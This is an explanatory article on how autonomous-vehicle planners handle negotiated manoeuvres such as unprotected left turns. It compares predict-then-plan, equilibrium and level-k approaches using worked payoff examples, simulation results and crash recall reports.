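# Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Among Different Types of Human Driver, Compared with Equilibrium and Level-k Planning

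## Why a car must plan for how other drivers will respond

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect what is around it, and software called the planner chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds. On an open road, the planner mostly keeps the car in its lane. Planning is harder where cars have to share a piece of road, such as at a merge, in a narrow gap between parked cars, or on an unprotected left turn, where the turning car has no green arrow and must cross oncoming traffic. In these places, whether the AV can go depends on what a human driver does, and what the human does depends partly on the AV.

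The planner therefore needs some assumption about how the human will respond. Robust planning chooses actions that work well across a population of possible drivers, both cautious and reckless. The two main alternatives, equilibrium planning and level-k planning, also come from game theory, but each assumes one account of how the human reasons. Researchers developed all three because they were dissatisfied with a simpler design that is still common.

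### Predicting first and planning second

The simpler design, called predict-then-plan, has two stages. The software forecasts where every other car will be over the next few seconds, and the planner then looks for a quick and safe path through that forecast. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the forecast cars as "unalterable moving obstacles", meaning that the planner assumes nothing the autonomous vehicle does will change how they move.

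There are decent reasons to build a car this way. Engineers can develop and test the two stages separately. The design also fits what an AV can know, since it has no access to other drivers' intentions and has to infer them from motion and context (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Forecasting traffic as if the AV's own actions did not affect it is a natural way to do that.

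Other drivers react to what an AV does. Suppose an AV is waiting to turn left as a car approaches from the other direction. The planner forecasts that the car will keep its speed, since oncoming cars usually do when the AV facing them is standing still. It finds no gap, so the AV waits, and the same thing happens with each car that follows. The forecast may be correct every time, but it leaves out the drivers who would have slowed down if the AV had started to move, and the AV never encounters that response while it waits. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *INTERACT* that more accurate forecasting cannot solve the problem, because the forecast does not depend on the AV's own plan.

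Roboticists first met this failure in robots that had to cross crowds of pedestrians. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) warned that a planner which models human and robot independently is prone to being either overcautious or overaggressive. A fixed forecast can miss a gap that would open, which makes the planner overcautious, or predict one that never opens, which makes it overaggressive.

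A crash of the second sort happened on April 8, 2025, when an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a filing to the US road-safety regulator, Zoox traced the fault to situations in which another car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, plan a path based on that prediction, and have no time left to correct it. The recall covered 270 vehicles. A driver creeping out of a driveway has an obvious reason to stop on seeing a robotaxi approach at over 40 mph.

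Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an earlier crash in which a driverless car was turning left across an intersection as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. The AV's software predicted that the other car would turn right into the AV's path, so the AV braked hard. The other car instead left the lane, went straight on and struck the AV's rear right side. Police put most of the fault on the speeding driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Neither company disclosed whether its forecasts took account of the AV's own plan, so the two crashes are evidence of the danger of relying on one forecast, but only indirect evidence about the two-stage design.

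*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners in simulation. All five used the same learned forecasting model and planning method, so they differed only in how the forecast and the plan connected. One was plain predict-then-plan. The researchers' own planner used the forecasting model to predict how the surrounding cars might respond to each of many candidate plans, and it took several possible responses into account. The simulated human drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative, and each planner had 20 runs per scenario.

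On the unprotected left turn, predict-then-plan collided in 5% of runs and got stuck in 15%, against 0% and 5% for the interactive planner. With 20 runs that is one collision against none and three deadlocks against one, which is thin evidence by itself. The merging results point the same way more firmly. Joining a road from an on-ramp took the predict-then-plan car 11.5 seconds on average, against 8.3 for the interactive planner, and it still collided in 10% of runs while the interactive planner never did. Being slower did not make it safer. When the task was to squeeze into an occupied neighbouring lane, it succeeded 37.5% of the time against 75%. (Those two rates, like the others for that scenario, fit 16 runs better than the stated 20.)

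Distelzweig and colleagues ran a cleaner test, on more scenes, of what happens when forecasts do not account for the AV's plan. Their planner normally forecasts a separate response to each of five candidate manoeuvres, and they replaced these with forecasts from the same model that did not depend on the plan. In 30 lane-change scenes, the overall score fell by 4.36 points from 89.07 out of 100. The AV became too cautious and made less progress along the route, while collisions did not change. On a more general benchmark of difficult scenes, the replacement made essentially no difference, scoring 0.14 points higher. Apparently most driving, even most difficult driving, involves little negotiation, and a fixed forecast works well there, which largely explains why the design has lasted.

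### The opposite mistake

The obvious fix is to make the forecast depend on the AV's plan, but then the AV needs a forecast to choose a plan and a plan to make the forecast. Mustafa and colleagues avoid this circularity by sampling many plans and making a forecast for each. *Driving is a Game* (2025) instead finds the best plan for one driver while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, then does the same for the next driver, and keeps cycling through them all.

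Neither method guarantees that the AV will forecast people's responses correctly. A model that has learned that people avoid collisions will tend to forecast that they will get out of the AV's way. According to the survey *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving is more aggressive when forecasts depend on the AV's plan and more passive when they don't. Fisac and colleagues identified the cause of the aggressive driving years earlier. Planners that use plan-dependent forecasts treat the human as a pure follower, who sees the AV's whole future path, treats it as fixed and adapts to it. Real drivers cannot see that path, and some would not yield to it even if they could.

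In the on-ramp experiment, Mustafa and colleagues included three planners that tied the forecast to the AV's plan more crudely, for example by keeping only the single likeliest response. These collided in 15% to 25% of runs, more often than predict-then-plan, because they counted on an approaching driver to yield and the driver did not. On the left turn, two of the three also had more collisions and more deadlocks than predict-then-plan. Accounting for the human's reaction is evidently not enough. A planner can also fail to make use of a correct prediction. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave existing integrated planners perfect predictions, meaning the true behaviour of the other cars under a given plan, and found that the planners drove no better.

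### The left turn as a game

Game theory compactly describes what the AV and the human each stand to gain. A game has players, here the AV and one oncoming human driver, and each player has a set of actions. Each combination of actions has a payoff (or utility) for each player, a number that scores the outcome, usually by combining safety with progress. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), a survey of such methods, also includes comfort and travel time.

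Suppose the AV can Go (complete the turn in front of the oncoming car), Creep (edge into the intersection without committing), or Wait. The human can Yield or Proceed. In each cell below, the AV's payoff comes first and the human's second.

| AV's action | Human yields | Human proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Creep | 6, 0 | −4, 5 |
| Wait | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

The numbers are illustrative. The AV gets 10 for completing the turn, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If the AV creeps forward and the human yields, the AV gains some ground. If the human proceeds, the AV has to stop short with its nose in the road. The human must then steer around it or slow a little, and gets 5 instead of the 10 a clear road would have given.

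A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The AV's best response is Go if the human yields and Wait if the human proceeds. The AV therefore has no dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the other player does. The human has none either, because the best response to Go is Yield, but the best response to Creep or Wait is Proceed. Lin and Tian note that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. Creep is never the AV's best response to a known human action, so it is useful only when the human's action is uncertain.

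The AV's best action depends on q, the probability that the human yields. On average, Go is worth 10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100 and Creep is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4. Wait is always worth 0. Creep beats Wait when 10q − 4 > 0, or q > 0.4. Go beats Creep only when 110q − 100 > 10q − 4, or q > 0.96. Creep is therefore the best choice when q is between 0.4 and 0.96.

| Chance q that the human yields | Best action for the AV |
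|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Wait |
| Between 0.4 and 0.96 | Creep |
| Above 0.96 | Go |

The upper threshold is high because the AV loses so much in a crash, and it rises with that loss. If the loss were 1,000, Go would be the best choice only when q is above 0.996, while the lower threshold would stay at 0.4. Errors in q also affect the estimated value of Go much more than that of Creep. Overestimating q by 0.1 makes Creep look 1 point better than it is and Go 11 points better. An AV that estimates q at 0.99 expects 8.9 points from Go, but if q is really 0.90, it averages −1 and crashes in one turn out of ten.

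So far q has been the same whatever the AV does, which is the predict-then-plan assumption. Without that assumption, each action has its own q. Suppose only 10% of drivers yield to an AV that sits still, but 60% would yield to one that edges forward. A planner that uses the 10% figure for every action values Creep at −3 and waits, although Creep's true value is 2. This is a small example of the frozen robot problem, and no amount of data about waiting AVs would reveal the error. Even with its own q, Go beats waiting only if that q exceeds 0.909.

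### Looking ahead and planning again

A real turn is a series of such decisions. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner looks at each one, typically a few seconds. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) models an intersection as a sequence of games, one every 2 seconds over a 6-second horizon. In each game, both drivers choose at the same moment whether to wait or proceed. Fisac and colleagues plan 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of the two cars, and leave the detailed steering to a second planner with a much shorter horizon. Both methods score a plan by adding up its payoffs over the horizon, though Sarkar and colleagues discount later payoffs. The planner can therefore choose an action that gains little now if it leads to large enough payoffs later.

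In the scheme that Mustafa and colleagues use, the AV plans a full sequence of controls, applies only the first, observes what the other cars did, and plans again from the new situation. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. Planners differ in how often they repeat the cycle, but for the left-turn example we can assume about once a second.

When the AV can replan, waiting does not give up the turn, because the AV can choose again a second later. Creeping lets it test how the other driver will respond, as human drivers often do. If q starts at 0.6, the AV creeps. If the oncoming car then brakes visibly, q may rise above 0.96 and the AV can go; if it speeds up, q drops below 0.4 and the AV stops where it is. Mustafa and colleagues attribute part of their planner's advantage to the same behaviour, because plans that provoke a clear reaction leave less uncertainty about a collision and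 so score better. The table undervalues Creep because it leaves out the value of this information.

The AV has limited time to learn about the other driver. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second, so the planner must eventually act on whatever value of q it has.

The AV cannot observe q, and planners differ mainly in what they assume about it. An equilibrium planner assumes that the human knows the same payoffs and is solving the same game, and predicts the human's action from the solution. A level-k planner assumes a fixed depth of reasoning, such as a human who best-responds to drivers who do not reason about anyone else. Other planners allow for several driver types, which differ in risk tolerance or in how they reason, and average over them, weighted by their probabilities. A robust planner instead picks the action with the best worst-case outcome across the driver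 types it cannot yet rule out.

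## Equilibrium planning: assuming the other driver solves the same game

An equilibrium planner predicts the human's action by solving the game. There are several ways to solve it, which differ in their assumptions about who moves first and what each driver can see. These methods give conflicting answers for the left turn.

### Nash equilibria of the left turn

Write u(a, b) for the AV's payoff when the AV plays a and the human plays b, and v(a, b) for the human's payoff. A pair of actions (a′, b′) is a Nash equilibrium if neither driver could gain by changing action alone:

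- u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) for every action a open to the AV
- v(a′, b′) ≥ v(a′, b) for every action b open to the human

In other words, each action is a best response to the other. Lin and Tian state the same condition for any number of vehicles.

With a small table, a planner can test every cell for equilibrium, one of the methods in *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025). Go/Yield is an equilibrium because the AV gets 10 and would get 6 by creeping or 0 by waiting, while the human gets 0 and would get −100 by proceeding. Wait/Proceed is also an equilibrium because the AV gets 0 and would get −4 or −100 by moving, while the human gets 10 and would get 0 by yielding. The other four cells are not equilibria. In Creep/Yield, for instance, the AV would rather go and the human would rather proceed.

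If the drivers may randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which the AV goes with probability 1/21 and otherwise creeps, and the human yields with probability 24/25. Each driver is willing to mix two actions only if both are worth the same. If the AV goes with probability g, yielding gives the human 0 and proceeding gives −100g + 5(1 − g) = 5 − 105g, so the two are equal when g = 1/21. Go and Creep are worth the same to the AV only when the human yields with probability 24/25, which makes both worth 5.6, while waiting is worth 0. The drivers crash when the AV goes and the human proceeds, which has probability 1/21 × 1/25, or about 0.2% per turn.

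This mixed equilibrium predicts human behaviour poorly. The human yields 96% of the time only because that probability makes the AV indifferent between its options. If the AV's penalty for a crash were larger, the human would yield more often, even though the human's own payoffs had not changed. Planners therefore mostly look for equilibria without randomisation, but *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* warns that a traffic scenario may have none.

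Real planners choose among continuous paths rather than three actions. They usually minimise costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, and look for a local Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could gain by slightly changing their own path. Finding a global equilibrium, in which no driver could gain from any change to their own path, is generally intractable, according to *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020).

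### When one driver moves first

Suppose now that the AV moves first and the human sees its move before choosing. The human's strategy is then a rule that gives a response to each AV action. One such rule is to proceed whatever the AV does. If the human follows it, the AV does best to wait, and if the AV waits, the human does best to proceed, so waiting and this rule form a Nash equilibrium. But if the AV had already begun its turn, few drivers would follow the rule, because proceeding would mean hitting the AV and losing 100, while yielding would lose nothing.

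Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats of this kind. It requires the strategies to be a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that the strategies themselves would never lead to. If s′ and t′ are the two drivers' strategies and h is any such point, then:

- u(s′, t′ | h) ≥ u(s, t′ | h) for every AV strategy s
- v(s′, t′ | h) ≥ v(s′, t | h) for every human strategy t

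The bar means that the payoffs count from h onwards. The usual way to find such an equilibrium is backward induction, which solves the last decision first and then works back. On the left turn, the human decides last and would yield if the AV chose Go, but proceed if it chose Creep or Wait. The AV can foresee this, so it compares payoffs of 10 for Go, −4 for Creep and 0 for Wait, and chooses Go.

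Stackelberg planning assumes the same order of moves, with the AV as leader and the human as follower. The human's best response to a, written r(a), is the b that maximises v(a, b), and the AV chooses the a that maximises u(a, r(a)). The calculation is the same as above, so the AV chooses Go.

If the human leads instead, yielding lets the AV go and gives the human a payoff of 0, while proceeding makes the AV wait and gives the human a payoff of 10, so the human proceeds. Leading is thus worth 10 to whichever driver does it. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) objects to this kind of asymmetry, saying that Stackelberg games give one player an unfair advantage. The solver paper *ALGAMES* (2019) reports that Stackelberg solutions can be too aggressive for the leader or too passive for the follower when the leader commits to a whole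 path in advance. It favors Nash equilibria when neither side has a special role.

The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists unprotected turns among the situations that suit Nash equilibrium, and reserves Stackelberg planning for cases where an AV commits to a manoeuvre and another road user responds. The same left turn can fit either model. If the AV rolls forward while the oncoming driver is checking a mirror, it has moved first, but the driver has not seen it and so cannot respond as Stackelberg planning assumes.

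### Choosing between the equilibria

Each of the two pure equilibria is stable once both drivers are in it, but the drivers still have to reach the same one. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions two classical criteria from game theory for choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance.

Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but the left turn has none because the AV prefers Go/Yield and the human prefers Wait/Proceed. In a two-by-two game, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each driver would take by deviating alone. Without Creep, those losses are 10 and 100 in Go/Yield, and 100 and 10 in Wait/Proceed. Both products are 1,000, so risk dominance doesn't select either equilibrium.

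If the AV aims for Go/Yield and the human for Wait/Proceed, the AV goes, the human proceeds and they crash. If each defers to the other, the AV waits, the human yields and nobody moves. An AV that has settled on Go/Yield predicts with certainty that the human will yield. But going is better than waiting only if the human yields at least 91% of the time, so the AV is relying on at least 91% of drivers to aim for the same equilibrium.

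Knowing the other driver's payoffs does not resolve this. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a game in which one of two cars meets debris on its side of the road. Each player knows the specifications that govern the other's behaviour, but the game still has two equilibria, and the players have no basis for choosing between them. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) argues that the hard part of driving interactions is coordinating on who goes first.

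One way to choose an equilibrium is to follow traffic law, which gives the oncoming driver priority and so selects Wait/Proceed. That is a sensible default, but an AV that always follows it is back to waiting for every approaching car.

Solvers improve an initial guess step by step, and in practice the equilibrium they reach often depends on that guess. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) describes this partial dependence and notes that different equilibria correspond to different passing orders. Engle and colleagues instead let the designer choose, by searching for the equilibrium that minimises an overall objective, such as a weighted sum of everyone's costs. In a merge with three robots, they changed the weights and got four distinct equilibria, ranging from an aggressive zip-merge to an over-cautious one. This is useful if all the cars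 share the objective, but a human driver doesn't know it.

Peters and colleagues have the robot work out which equilibrium the humans are playing. With two players who must cross paths, they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each passing order, and the player who went first did slightly better. With three players they found eight, one for each of the six possible passing orders and two in which everyone circles the same way. Their robot starts with 50 random guesses, solves the game from each, and gives more weight to the equilibria that best predict how the others move. At every step it acts on the most likely one.

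Peters and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three players. Costs were lower for all the players when the robot inferred which equilibrium the humans were playing than when it picked one at random and kept to it. Random choice is a weak baseline, so this comparison favors the method. The simulated humans also came from the same game solver, so one of the sampled equilibria was likely to describe them well, and Peters and colleagues assume that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a robot can identify which equilibrium people are playing if they are playing one.

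Designers can also fix the roles in advance, for example by making the AV the leader. Qi and colleagues argue that this fails when the other agent was designed with different roles, and also when the two agents share a design, because both then claim priority. They cite reports of AVs from one company getting stuck with each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. In their method, each agent keeps every acceptable outcome open and settles on one as the other agent's movements reveal a preference. They prove that the method coordinates under stated conditions. One is that the other agent is committed to one of the acceptable outcomes, so the proof does not cover a driver who has not noticed the AV.

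### What the drivers must know about each other

A fact is common knowledge when both drivers know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Sarkar and colleagues argue that Nash and Stackelberg planners both depend on the AV and the human agreeing about what kind of reasoning they are engaged in. For the left turn, the assumption breaks down into four premises:

1. The human is playing the same game as the AV, with the same players, actions and horizon.
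2. Each driver knows the other's payoffs.
3. Each driver always chooses a best response.
4. The drivers agree on who leads or, if nobody does, on which equilibrium they are playing.

The assumption that the AV and the other driver are playing the same game can fail even when both behave normally. The other driver may be watching a pedestrian, or may be thinking only about the next second while the AV plans for the next five.

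Of the assumptions behind equilibrium planning, papers on solvers are most open about known payoffs. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, restrict their method to games in which everyone's costs and vehicle dynamics are common knowledge. In mixed traffic, someone has to supply the human's costs, and the obvious source is the AV's own. For example, *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds the cost functions of the AV and its opponent from the same three components, including comfort. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, call access to everyone's objectives "often unrealistic" when robots interact with humans.

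One wrong payoff is enough to cause a crash. Suppose the oncoming driver has heard that robotaxis always brake, and so expects to get 5, not −100, if both cars go. Proceeding is now the driver's better choice whatever the AV does, and Wait/Proceed is the only equilibrium. An AV still using the original table finds two equilibria, and if it plans as a Stackelberg leader, it goes. The driver, acting rationally on their own payoffs, also proceeds, and the cars collide.

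The best-response premise is probably the one most often criticized, and *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* lists strong rationality assumptions among the limits of classical Nash equilibrium. It is also the easiest to relax, because a planner can assume that the human usually, but not always, makes good choices. The premise that drivers agree on roles is harder to relax, and it can fail even when the other three hold, as the left turn shows.

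The four failures need different fixes, so it matters which assumption a method drops. Methods that consider several driver types, including equilibria with uncertain types, mainly drop the assumption that payoffs are known.

### Fisac and colleagues' two-level planner

Solving a game over several seconds with a realistic vehicle model takes too much computation, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the cars. Fisac and colleagues therefore use their simplified model for the 5-second "strategic" game and the detailed one only for a tactical planner that looks half a second ahead.

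The strategic game describes the encounter by the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the AV's position across the road. A richer version adds the human's position across the road. A grid divides these quantities into cells, about 74,000 in the simpler version and 227,000 in the richer one. The computation then runs backwards from the end of the 5 seconds. At each time step, for every cell on the grid, it does the following:

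1. For each AV action, score every human response by its immediate reward to the human plus the value to the human of the state it leads to.
2. Turn those scores into probabilities, with better responses more likely.
3. Average the AV's reward and future value over those probabilities.
4. Choose the AV action with the highest average, and store the resulting value for each driver.

This is a Stackelberg game in feedback form. The human responds to the AV's current action without knowing its plan for the whole 5 seconds. Solving the game gives a table of how good each situation is for the AV. The computation is heavy, so Fisac and colleagues run it beforehand.

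The tactical planner runs while the car drives. It uses the detailed vehicle model to optimise five steps of 0.1 seconds each. Its objective is the sum of the rewards over those steps plus the stored value of the state in which the plan ends. The stored value accounts for what happens after that half second, so the planner steers towards positions from which the rest of the encounter should go well.

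Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated human driver. In a hard merge, where the AV started behind the human in the neighbouring lane, the tactical planner alone overtook but never merged. With either version of the strategic game, it did both. In an overtaking test, the tactical planner alone accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the simpler strategic game, the AV overtook the human, reaching a top speed of 39.94 m/s, nearly 5 m/s above its target. With the richer game, the AV first drove up behind the human to press them to change lanes, and went around if they didn't. The designers had included a preference for being ahead of the human in the AV's reward, which accounts for some of this pushiness.

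The gain did not come from the longer horizon alone. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and started it from several different initial paths, which made it too slow to use in real driving. The AV still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 m/s, the AV braked abruptly to avoid a collision, because it had kept expecting the human to speed up out of its way. The planner was again assuming that the human knows the AV's path in advance and adapts to it, as a pure follower would.

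A second test isolated the same assumption. When a planner adjusts the AV's path a, its reward R changes directly, and it may also change because the human's best response b shifts:

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂b)(db/da)

The second term is the AV's estimate of its influence over the human. Earlier planners included it, but Fisac and colleagues left it out. When they put it back, the AV tried to merge in the hard-merge test before it had finished overtaking, and it collided. The AV's plan relied on the human making room for a path the human could not see. In other situations the term changed nothing, and it takes a lot of computation, so Fisac and colleagues advise dropping it.

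These are individual case studies with one simulated driver and no collision rates, but they show how the pure-follower assumption leads to overconfidence.

The last test varied the planner's confidence in its model of the human. In step 2 above, the probability of a human response b is proportional to exp(λ × b's score), where λ is a precision parameter that Fisac and colleagues call the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the modeled human acts at random, and at large λ the human almost always picks the best response. The AV overtook when λ was 1 but stayed behind when λ was below 0.3.

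The left turn has a similar switch, although its numbers are on a different scale. At λ = 0.05 the human yields to Go 99.3% of the time, so Go is worth 9.3 to the AV and it goes. At λ = 0.02 the human yields 88% of the time, which lowers the value of Go to −3.1. Creep is worth 0.75, so the AV creeps.

Lowering λ is a simple way to make an AV more careful, but it relaxes only the assumption that drivers always choose a best response. A noisy driver occasionally proceeds against a turning AV by mistake, while a driver who expects robotaxis to brake does so every time. Lowering λ to account for the second driver also makes the planner more hesitant with all the drivers who would reliably have yielded, and the planner still does not infer which type of driver it is facing.

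### Drivers who accept a good-enough action

Sarkar and colleagues relax the same premise differently. Their drivers satisfice, meaning they accept any action that is good enough. Each action has a safety score between −1 and 1, based on the smallest gap between the two cars, and a progress score between 0 and 1. Each driver has a type γ, also between −1 and 1, which is the level of safety the driver is comfortable with. An action's payoff is its safety score if that score is at or below γ, and its progress score otherwise. A driver with a low γ therefore starts caring about progress at a lower safety score.

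The model first finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction. It then widens that equilibrium into a set of acceptable actions, in one of two ways.

In a safety-satisfied perfect equilibrium, a driver may take any action whose safety score, against the other driver's equilibrium action, is at least the smaller of γ and the safety score of the driver's own equilibrium action. If the equilibrium action scores 0.5, a driver with γ = 0.2 accepts any action that scores at least 0.2. If it scores −0.1, the same driver accepts any action that scores at least −0.1, because even the equilibrium action is less safe than the driver would like.

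A maneuver-satisfied perfect equilibrium depends on the type of manoeuvre. If the equilibrium action is to wait, any way of waiting is acceptable, provided that it has a higher payoff than every way of proceeding. Sarkar and colleagues add that condition because some actions that count as waiting, such as a rolling stop, can have a lower payoff than proceeding.

Both definitions are more believable than perfect optimisation, and unlike λ, both give a reason why drivers fall short of it. But safety satisficing sets only a minimum, so a driver who brakes far more than necessary passes as easily as one who follows the equilibrium closely. The model can therefore be consistent with very different behaviour, and its fit to recorded traffic depends heavily on the assumed γ. Both definitions also start from an equilibrium that Sarkar and colleagues compute as if the drivers knew each other's types.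 If the game has two equilibria, the acceptable actions depend on which one the computation started from. Satisficing relaxes the assumption that drivers best-respond, but still assumes that they know each other's payoffs and agree on an equilibrium.

### Faster solvers

For years the strongest practical objection to equilibrium planning was that it was too slow, but recent solvers have weakened that objection considerably. They generally look for a generalised Nash equilibrium, which adds shared constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars, to the ordinary definition. Many use variants of Newton's method to find paths at which every driver's cost has zero slope, allowing for the constraints.

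*ALGAMES* was an early fast solver of this kind, but it scaled poorly with the number of players, according to *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025). In 2020, Peters and colleagues needed 285 milliseconds on average to find one equilibrium from scratch for five players. By September 2026, *PDO-Split*, by Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, was planning for eight miniature race cars in under 200 milliseconds per cycle. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but 200 milliseconds is short enough to allow replanning several times a second.

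The gain comes from separating the part of the game in which the drivers' interests align from the part in which they compete. PDO-Split solves the aligned part once per step and then corrects for the competition. The method works when competition is weak. Zhang and colleagues measured competition on a scale where 0 means that interests align completely, and found an average of 0.00000004 in a six-car highway merge, against 0.0002 in racing. The measure describes only small changes to paths around one point, so a low value does not show that merging drivers hardly disagree. Two drivers can want nearly the same small adjustments and still disagree completely about who goes first.

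*Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* reports a solver more than four times faster than earlier Newton methods, averaging 120 milliseconds in tests on miniature cars. A point where every cost has zero slope may be a saddle point, where some driver could still do better, so a fast solver can return an answer that is not an equilibrium. The new solver pushes away from such points, and more of its answers are local equilibria, although it fails to converge slightly more often. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, add a check that certifies whether an answer is a local equilibrium. Engle and colleagues look for global equilibria on a grid of possible motions, which takes seconds, so they plan only once.

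Other work extends fast solvers to uncertain intentions, as *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) does.

In the race-car experiments, a single planner computed the paths of all the cars, and every car followed its path. The experiments are a fair test of speed, but they cannot show whether a driver the planner does not control would play the equilibrium, which is what an AV needs to know at a left turn.

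Rabbani and colleagues come closer to that situation. Their planner is not given the other player's costs. A neural network, trained on about 27,000 example trajectories, predicts the other player's response to the AV's path, and the planner looks for a path that is optimal given that response. They compared it on 1,200 simulated two-car racing starts with two solvers that were given both players' costs. Iterative best response plans for one car at a time, while DGSQP solves for both cars together.

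| Solver | Knows the other player's costs | Found a solution | Median time | Solutions that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative best response | Yes | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 8.4% |
| DGSQP | Yes | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 0.8% |
| Learned response | No | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 7.1% |

The learned version performed reasonably well for a planner with less information, but it found no solution in three cases out of ten, nearly always because it classified the problem as infeasible. Another 7% of its solutions brought the cars too close together. Rabbani and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and a check for situations unlike the training data. The planner no longer needs the other driver's payoffs as input, but it now depends on the training data including drivers like the one it meets.

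## Level-k planning: assuming the other driver reasons a fixed number of steps

An equilibrium planner predicts the human correctly only if both drivers settle on the same solution. Level-k planning drops that requirement and assumes that people reason about each other for a small, fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver does not reason about the other driver. A level-1 driver best-responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver best-responds to level-1 drivers, and so on.

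Each level depends only on the one below, so the calculation is not circular, and it usually gives a single answer where the equilibrium calculation gave two. But unlike an equilibrium planner, a level-k planner needs the human's level and a description of how level-0 drivers behave.

### Evidence from games in the laboratory

Level-k reasoning grew out of experiments on how people play games. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each choose a number from 0 to 100. A prize of about $13 went to whoever came closest to p times the average, and everyone knew p. When p is 1/2, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if everyone chose the same positive number, any player could win outright by choosing a lower one.

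Reasoning in steps leads to a different choice. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of about 50 and picks 25. Someone who expects the others to pick 25 picks 12.5. Someone who reasons n steps picks 50pⁿ.

In the first round, nobody chose the equilibrium number, 0, when p was 1/2 or 2/3. Almost half of the choices in those sessions were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and in all sessions only 6% to 10% were at three steps or more. With p = 1/2 the average was about 27, so the best number was about 13.5. A player who reasoned two steps was much closer to it than one who played the equilibrium. The numbers fell over three more rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps.

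*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten earlier studies, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that some participant took. Wright and Leyton-Brown then allowed equilibrium players to choose at random part of the time, and the model fitted best when well over half of its prediction was random. Of the established models, quantal level-k, which combines a limited depth of reasoning with noisy choices, performed best.

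The participants in these studies played for small sums, and most chose from a printed table of payoffs. A driver has only a few seconds to decide, has years of practice, and risks a crash. The experiments are good evidence that people reason only a few steps, but weak evidence for the exact number of steps a car's planner should assume.

### The left turn, level by level

Let a_k and b_k be the actions of the AV and the human at level k. Once a level-0 rule has fixed a_0 and b_0, the rest follow:

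- a_k is the action a that maximises u(a, b_{k−1})
- b_k is the action b that maximises v(a_{k−1}, b)

One level-0 model is the maxmax rule, under which a driver picks the action with the highest possible payoff, ignoring what the other driver would have to do for it to happen. Sarkar and colleagues use it as a baseline because it had matched recorded traffic better than other simple rules. On the left turn, the human's highest payoff is 10, for driving past a waiting AV, so a level-0 human proceeds. The AV's highest payoff is also 10, for completing the turn, so a level-0 AV turns.

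| Level | AV | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go | Proceed |
| 1 | Wait | Yield |
| 2 | Go | Proceed |
| 3 | Wait | Yield |

A level-1 AV expects the human to proceed, so it waits. A level-1 human expects the AV to go, so they yield. A level-2 AV expects the human to yield, so it goes. A level-3 AV expects a level-2 human, who proceeds, so it waits. The AV keeps alternating between waiting and going as its level increases. Reasoning more steps makes it neither more accurate nor more careful, and it never creeps forward, because at every level it is certain what the human will do.

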